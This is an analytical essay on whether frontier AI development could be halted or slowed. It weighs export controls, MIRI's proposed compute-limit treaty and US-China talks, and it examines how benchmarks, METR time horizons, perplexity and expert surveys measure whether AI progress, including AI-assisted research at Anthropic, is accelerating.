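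Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, gave a far higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He estimated that the compute needed to match earlier models fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, counting gains from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. He presented this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

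The two estimates measure different things. Scher's figure is about catching up, and a lab that is catching up can use methods that others discovered, and sometimes answers from the leader's model. By Epoch's estimates, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after its release, with about an eleventh of the training compute, though Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. This comparison is a poor basis for an annual rate, since part of the saving may have come from studying or copying OpenAI's work.

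Under a compute limit, the higher rate is probably the better guide to how soon many developers could reproduce today's frontier models, because they could learn from the existing ones. The lower rate seems better for estimating how fast anyone could go beyond those models, though even it may be too high. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that most past gains came from a few changes that help large models much more than small ones. If so, a developer limited to small training runs would benefit less. It would also have less compute for the experiments that lead to new methods.

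Chips still matter as training becomes more efficient. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argues that DeepSeek's cheap models strengthened the case for export controls. A lab with more chips can use the same efficient methods to train a better model, so it stays ahead as long as everyone is free to train. A fixed limit on training removes the leader's advantage while the methods continue to spread.

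### A one-sided halt and a joint one

Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This argument holds only if Chinese developers would carry on, keep enough of their pace to overtake the US labs, and build something worse for the world than those labs would have built. The measured lags suggest that Chinese developers could catch up with US labs that had stopped. It is far less certain that they could go much further on their own chips.

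thezvi reads this as an objection only to a one-sided pause, and finds it fairly weak even then. He thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei implies, doubts that China would push the frontier very far by itself, and believes the United States has ways to manage the risk. That view fits the evidence on chips better than the evidence on benchmarks.

If China stopped too, this reason would disappear. Amodei's other reasons, AI's benefits and his confidence that labs can build it safely, make a halt undesirable but not infeasible. To show that a joint halt is infeasible, he would need to argue that governments could never agree to one or verify compliance.

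His own plan makes that harder to argue, since its last step is coordination with authoritarian governments. An agreement to go slowly needs inspectors just as much as an agreement to stop. It may even be harder to check, because inspectors would have to work out how much each permitted training run had improved a model, whereas under a halt any large run would be a violation. Slowing down does have a political advantage over stopping, since a government that hopes to win the race may be much more willing to accept a slower one than to give up.

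### What an enforced halt would act on

Governments could intervene at three points between a chip factory and a finished model.

Chip production is the most concentrated part of AI development. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A few governments could therefore track or stop the supply of new chips, but they would still have to find the millions already in use.

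Large data centres are fairly easy to find, since they draw hundreds of megawatts and show up in satellite images. It is harder to tell what the chips inside are doing, because running a model for customers and training a new one can use the same hardware. Reinforcement learning makes the two look even more alike, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time generating answers. Inspectors would need access to workload records, or chips that report their own use.

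A rule about training runs comes closest to serving the purpose of a halt, but it relies on the other two. A government can ban runs above a certain number of operations, but it then has to catch developers who split a run across several sites or don't report it.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, leaves these options open. The signatories demand a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. They don't name an enforcer or define a threshold, so an inspector would have nothing to measure. This vagueness made it easy for people with very different politics to sign.

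MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, November 2025), is much more specific. A coalition led by the United States and China would:

- ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴;
- ban more than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model;
- require owners of more than 16 chips of the H100 type, Nvidia's flagship from 2022, to register them and keep them in monitored sites;
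- track new chips from the factory onwards;
- ban research that would make AI more capable or training more efficient.

The agreement's compute limits are very low. Kimi K2.5 used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, almost six times what the agreement would allow, and GPT-5 used perhaps 66 times the allowed amount. Scher and colleagues want that margin because better algorithms would reduce it, and the research ban is meant to slow those improvements.

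A rough calculation shows how much depends on that ban. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak. Sixteen of them, the most that anyone could own without registering, would take five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms improved threefold a year for two years, those chips could reach the same capability in about 200 days. If algorithms improved 16-fold a year, it would take a week. This ignores memory limits, which would slow a small cluster. A coalition could lower the limits each year to compensate, but at the higher rate it would soon be policing machines that a small business could afford.

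The research ban is also the hardest part to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but a useful idea may fit on a few pages, and experiments on small models look like ordinary academic work. The coalition would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Many researchers would object to a ban on publishing mathematics, and some would probably carry on in secret.

The agreement can't recall models that companies have already released. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and improve it with better tools, even if further training is illegal. Countries that don't join could also attract the researchers and chips that others restrict. The coalition would respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force, which might start a war. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they concede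 that the political will doesn't exist and that future advances could make the plan less effective.

### Chinese views and the talks with Washington

Chinese scholars have raised some of the same problems. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a response to Anthropic's June essay, gives three practical reasons to be sceptical of a joint pause. Companies can train in private data centres while claiming to have slowed down. AI would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated. Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups work on AI, so no agreement could cover them all.

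The last of these is weaker than it sounds, since very few of those groups can afford a frontier training run, though it becomes stronger if algorithms improve quickly. The Fudan analysis also expresses the suspicion that the call for a pause has commercial motives, and notes that Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing three days before it published the essay. From Beijing, an American company that asks for a global pause while it is ahead and also supports export controls looks much like a competitor protecting its lead.

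Chinese academics differ in their views. Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, so at least some senior researchers there support a ban.

The Chinese government is more open to cooperation on AI than to restraint. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That statement does not commit China to slowing AI development, and two of his ministries had just objected to the American chip rules of 16 November.

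US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Bessent said that the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

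The Shenzhen meeting added two promises. Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but didn't explain what they would be or when they would apply. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Trump also said at the summit that he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence.

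By early December, the two governments had a dialogue and plans for a hotline, but had announced no limit on training. A hotline could help after an accident like OpenAI's in July, but neither government could use it to verify that the other country's labs had stopped a training run. Shared testing methods might eventually be more useful for a joint slowdown, because inspectors from both countries would need to agree on which models are dangerous before they could enforce a rule about them.

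Amodei wants to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation, and Washington is doing roughly that. The United States could offer to ease the controls in exchange for a verifiable agreement, and keeping them would limit how fast China could go if talks failed. But the controls also give Beijing a reason to suspect that any proposed slowdown is meant to keep it behind. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January.

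## What the measurements show about the pace of progress

Anyone who wants to verify an agreed slowdown, or judge a pause by one lab acting alone, needs to know how fast models are improving. People who say that AI "isn't slowing down" may mean that capability is still rising, that it is rising faster than before, or that AI itself is causing the acceleration. Two reliable measurements can show a rise, but showing a change in the rate takes at least three. Researchers who want to attribute the change to AI also have to estimate how fast progress would have been without its help, which nobody can observe directly.

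### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two before the best models master them. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, combines dozens of benchmarks so that researchers can compare models from different years. Epoch gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, then looks for the values that best fit this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

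A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 15 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score about 82%, and one 30 points above it about 95%. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra can be compared without taking the same tests, as long as models released between them connect the two sets of tests.

Epoch fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a point has no meaning outside the index. Its published scores include these:

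| Model | Release | Score | Points per year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Capability is clearly still rising. The apparent steady acceleration in the last column depends on which models are in the table. Without GPT-5, the rate from o1 to GPT-6 Astra is 14 points a year, with no sign of a change during that period.

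More frequent launches can also look like faster progress. If a chart holds the best score flat until a new record, a lab that releases three small upgrades instead of one large one will raise the line earlier. To guard against this, Epoch AI also draws a version that rises evenly between records, and fits eight different curves to each version.

A higher ECI score doesn't always mean a more useful model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the index, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. After trying Astra, Zvi judged in *AI #197* that it was more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. That is one user's opinion, but the ECI reflects only what its benchmarks test.

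### METR's time horizon

The evaluator METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert takes. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR's researchers combined three sets of tasks, from snippets of software work that take a person a second to research problems on which experts get eight hours. For each model, they fit a curve that relates success rate to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

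*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, about 3 hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and has not published a robust figure for a newer model.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimates that the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. AISI later estimated a doubling time of about four months, using a success rate of 80%. Four months is the safer figure because METR corrected its method in March and cut some recent horizons by up to 20%.

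The measured horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the curve is logistic, like the one in Epoch's formula, those two figures imply that the odds of success fall by a third each time a task doubles in length. On that curve, the horizon at 95% success would be about two minutes.

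In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that the tasks cover only software. He is right that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can reliably do two days of office work. But his objections bear more on how capable models are than on how fast they are improving. In *Against the METR graph*, even Witkin, who thinks the chart shows almost nothing about AI's wider effects, accepts that horizons have grown at a similar rate under both success rates.

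Witkin also criticises the small, unrepresentative group of people who provided the human times. If they took twice as long as typical experts on every task, every horizon would be double its true length, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones. That is possible, because long tasks are expensive to time and METR has few of them.

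The shortage of hard tasks is a more serious problem for measuring recent progress. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR could only estimate that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration early in 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact. The flat curve adds to the uncertainty because, by the arithmetic above, a model that improves from 50% to 60% on tasks of a given length has already doubled its horizon.

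### Perplexity

At the end of November, OpenAI published a measure based on how well a model predicts text rather than how well it does tasks. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Better predictions give a lower log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If those probabilities were 50% and 25%, the log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04. The perplexity is e to that power, or 2.8, so the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

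In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Recent models are below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to going from about 2.7 equally likely options for each token to about 2.1. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*).

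Perplexity has an advantage over benchmarks, because OpenAI can use the same text for years without having to write harder questions. But it measures only pretraining. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over that period the best score on Epoch's index rose by more than 24 points, mainly because OpenAI and others taught models to reason during later training. Anyone who followed only perplexity in 2025 could have concluded that OpenAI had stopped making progress.

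The way a model divides text into tokens also affects the measurement. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before will go from 0.91 to 0.96. OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o, and Zvi notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, models may have improved somewhat during the years when the chart is flat. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole curve's shape is an artifact. Zvi doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data.

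The score also has a floor above zero, because no model could predict every token with certainty, and no one knows what that floor is. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the removable error if the floor is 0.6, but about a quarter if it is 0.3. Pachocki warns that, near the floor, small improvements in perplexity would correspond to large gains in intelligence.

Comparing labs is even harder. Microsoft was able to report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the test text. Other labs would need a shared text and a measure that counts bytes instead of tokens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also cites Google DeepMind researchers who caution that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

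### ARC-AGI-3

A single benchmark can make progress look much faster than it is, even when every reported number is correct. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

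On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A harness is the software that shows a model the game, carries out its moves and manages what the model can see of earlier turns.

OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. Its score of 99.9% is about 70 points higher than Opus 5's score in July, six weeks earlier. The like-for-like gain is 32.5 points, and the other 37 came from changing the software around the model. Customers who use those software features do get a more capable system, but the higher score can't be compared with an older model's score unless the older model is run with similar software.

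Even the like-for-like rise, from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months, is a poor guide to the overall pace. In Epoch's formula, a model's score on one benchmark changes fastest around 50% and slowly near 0% or 100%. A steady increase in capability can therefore leave a score near zero for years and then raise it sharply within months.

### Has the pace changed?

For the industry as a whole, the clearest acceleration came in 2024. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score on its index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, it estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress was therefore faster than in 2023, but not obviously faster in 2026 than in 2025. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September 2026 that the rate had not kept climbing, and the public index supports his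 claim.

METR's later findings about Anthropic are harder to reconcile with that view. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing researchers for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for this work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

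The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Estimates of the speed-up vary a good deal:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
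| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

Unreleased models account for part of the difference between this and the public record. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. METR also had scores for three internal models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

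But the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier by catching up, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this explains much of Anthropic's public acceleration. METR offers two other possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

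METR lists further weaknesses, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. An increase at Anthropic is still more likely than not, since METR's interval does not include zero change and its other evidence pointed the same way. It is unclear whether the increase is close to 40% or 100%.

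**Real work inside the labs**

Naam's November essay uses data on tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google gave to AI. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

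The gap in level is partly due to different baselines. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for a tenfold difference still leaves a gap of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google.

The slow growth is more important here, but it was measured over only a few months at one company. Staff may have given better models harder jobs, which would hold down the success rate. OpenAI also restricted internal use of its most capable models during part of that period, and those pauses could explain some of the slow growth. Naam's data are a good reason not to turn a benchmark trend directly into a forecast of research automation, but they don't show that the models stopped improving.

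### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic comes from the company's use of AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Part of METR's reasoning, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that new data, extra hiring or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

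The 80% applies only to the increase in pace. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.7. That is compatible with Anthropic's statement in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its development speed due to AI. However, the same calculation would give a multiplier of 2.1 if the overall pace had tripled, and only 1.2 if it had risen by 30%.

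Anthropic was less certain about how much AI had sped up its research than its public statements implied. In August it told the public that AI had sped up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and that Anthropic thought exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

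Others cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's team had some disagreements. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and promised a report by Anthropic.

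Other evidence on AI's contribution points in different directions:

- **OpenAI's explanation of its own progress.** Perplexity fell steeply in 2026, but OpenAI credits this mostly to long-term research and compute investments, and less to automation. It says AI made meaningful design contributions to its most recent models.
- **Work that Claude leads.** Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Its own models made the ratings.
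- **Spending.** Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because labs also spend money on experiments and people.
- **A direct test.** METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. The best two managed real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported in July. The models were older than those behind Anthropic's recent progress.

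Staff surveys give far higher numbers. Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering informal polls, and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if coding takes half of a project's time and becomes 12 times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times faster.

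People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) warned that its follow-up left out some of the developers and tasks that might benefit most from AI, so the true speed-up could be much higher than measured.

AI is probably contributing substantially to progress at Anthropic, mostly by assisting people. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that models on their own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. There is less evidence about other labs, and OpenAI describes a smaller role for AI.

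### Could these measures reveal a pause?

At 15 points a year, losing six weeks of progress, the minimum length of Anthropic's pretraining delay, would leave a model 1.7 points lower on Epoch's index. That gap is larger than the one revision mentioned in Epoch's tables for o1, from 142.3 to 142.7, but ordinary variation between releases can easily hide it. For example, a straight line from o1 to GPT-6 Astra passes through 151.7 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. GPT-5 was therefore 1.7 points below the line, the same gap a six-week delay would cause, although OpenAI had announced no pause in its training.

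Suppose scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, a figure invented for this example. A researcher would then need about 11 frontier models from before the pause and 11 from after it to detect a drop of 1.7 points with reasonable confidence, even if the underlying rate of progress stayed constant. A six-month halt by every leading developer would be much easier to detect, because it would leave scores about 7.5 points below the trend.

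Time horizons are even less suitable. With a four-month doubling time, six weeks of progress lengthens a horizon by about 27%. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress. METR's 20% correction in March was equivalent to more than five weeks of progress.

Perplexity measurements may eventually be precise enough to show a delay in pretraining, but OpenAI mostly paused reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not measure. Anthropic did delay pretraining, but it has not published a series of perplexity measurements. Zvi suggests that legal restrictions following its stock-market listing may prevent it from publishing one before 14 December.

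METR's study covers Anthropic's first slowdown, in late summer. Two of the three internal models finished training between August and October, and METR still estimated that the company was progressing at twice its earlier rate. A large loss of speed is therefore unlikely, but an estimate based on a year of data could easily miss a delay of a few weeks. There is even less data on the second slowdown, because the model it delayed hasn't started pretraining.

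## Who says that progress has not slowed

Epoch AI noted in a review of forecasts for 2025 that researchers often begin AI papers by remarking on how fast the field is moving, but few say how fast that is. People who say that everyone informed agrees progress hasn't slowed are also vague about the pace, and some of them also mean that the present pace will lead to AGI fairly soon. Many people believe that models are still improving without believing that AGI will come that soon or that progress has sped up.

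It's unclear who counts as informed about AI progress. Lab employees have seen the unreleased models, but their pay depends on what investors think of those models. University researchers have less money at stake and mostly work with what the labs release. Professional forecasters have good records on other subjects, though many have never trained a model.

### What the surveys asked

Three recent surveys each reached at least a hundred people. AI Impacts published the fourth round of its researcher survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record), described its spring round in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).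 The news site Cybernews surveyed researchers in October, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* report the results.

| Survey | Who answered | When | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 1,580 researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023 | December 2024 | The year with a 50% chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
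| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts and superforecasters | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | The year most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Cybernews | 103 researchers who had published on AI | 1 to 9 October 2026 | When AI will match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% said it already does, 24% within two years, 19% in three to five years |

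These forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on the definition at least as much as on the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Cybernews used a less demanding definition, and a fifth of its respondents thought AI already met it. Even small changes in wording matter. AI Impacts asked when every task could be automated, and when every occupation could be. The answer for occupations was 2098, 56 years later than for tasks, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap.

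If AI improves exactly as fast as people expect, their forecast date stays the same from year to year. AI Impacts' date moved from 2047 in its 2023 survey to 2042 in its 2024 survey, so the expected wait fell from 24 years to 18. The date for all occupations moved from 2116 to 2098. Progress seems to have been faster than researchers expected. It wasn't necessarily accelerating, because someone who had underestimated a steady pace would also bring the date forward. Only 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and it thinks that staff at frontier labs are underrepresented because their employers now publish less.

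The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how much AI would matter by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 11% of participants lowered their estimate by more than one level, compared with 15% who raised it by that much.

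The panel's closest forecast to one about pace was for METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, compared with about four months in recent estimates. The same experts expected 8 hours by 2030, little more than one further doubling in at least three years, so they in effect predicted a sharp slowdown.

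On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The record had already risen by more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert expected for the rest of the year. A single model can be an outlier, and people's answers to separate questions aren't always consistent. Still, it would be odd to cite this panel as part of a consensus that progress will continue at its recent pace.

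An earlier round did include a broad question about speed. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and experts gave 28% to slow and 23% to rapid. The institute first reported these figures as the chances of each scenario, but it had asked what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of the others to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after readers complained. Respondents also could not say that progress would stop, since all three scenarios included some progress.

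In the panel's first report, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded that most of its forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, in November 2026. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This early success fits the pattern of experts being too cautious, though it doesn't refute a 60% forecast by itself.

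People who follow AI more closely were less surprised. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* compares 2025 with the combined forecast from a survey that anyone could enter. It finds that benchmark progress was about as fast as forecast and that revenue was higher.

Researchers have asked directly about acceleration only in small groups. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up under several hypothetical conditions. Because the pilot was small and its questions were conditional, it can't support a claim about what informed people think is happening now.

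The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than a hundred experts, comes closer to an official expert view. The contributors thought it plausible that by 2030 progress would slow or level off, perhaps for lack of data or energy. They thought it also might continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. The report came out in February, before the summer in which Amodei says the pace changed, but its wide range of scenarios shows how little the contributors could rule out at the start of the year.

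### What insiders claim

Amodei makes the strongest claim about pace, saying that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. METR's later study provides evidence that the pace increased at Anthropic, but it can't confirm when. Its baseline ended in October 2025, so a speed-up that began in late 2025 would fit its results just as well. The study also covered only Anthropic, while Amodei was describing the whole industry.

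OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), is more careful. He writes in *An Alien Mind* that internal results give him "a strong expectation that this speed of progress could be sustained" into recursive self-improvement, and he thinks the next few years are likely to bring jumps at least as large as those since 2023. He claims that progress won't slow and that AI will increasingly drive it, which is much weaker than claiming that it has already sped up. He attributes most past progress to growing compute and describes new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. If he's right, the pace depends heavily on whether labs can keep buying more chips.

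Pachocki doesn't publish the internal results, so outsiders have to take his expectation on trust. He concedes that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others, which is a reason to be cautious about benchmark scores. OpenAI's figures from the same week are also less impressive than its leaders' tone suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents had succeeded at some tasks lasting four to eight hours, but that more than half of those successes needed a person to step in at least once. Researchers handed over very little of their high-level planning to the agents.

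The largest group of insiders to speak publicly signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. That day, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list and counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) noted that there were 1,324 a few days later, including Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs his own lab.

Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They find it hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but see a real risk that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

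Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the appeal as a request for tools to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The more than a thousand people who backed it therefore agreed that a dangerous acceleration might come, but didn't have to agree that it had begun. They are a small minority of the people who work at these companies.

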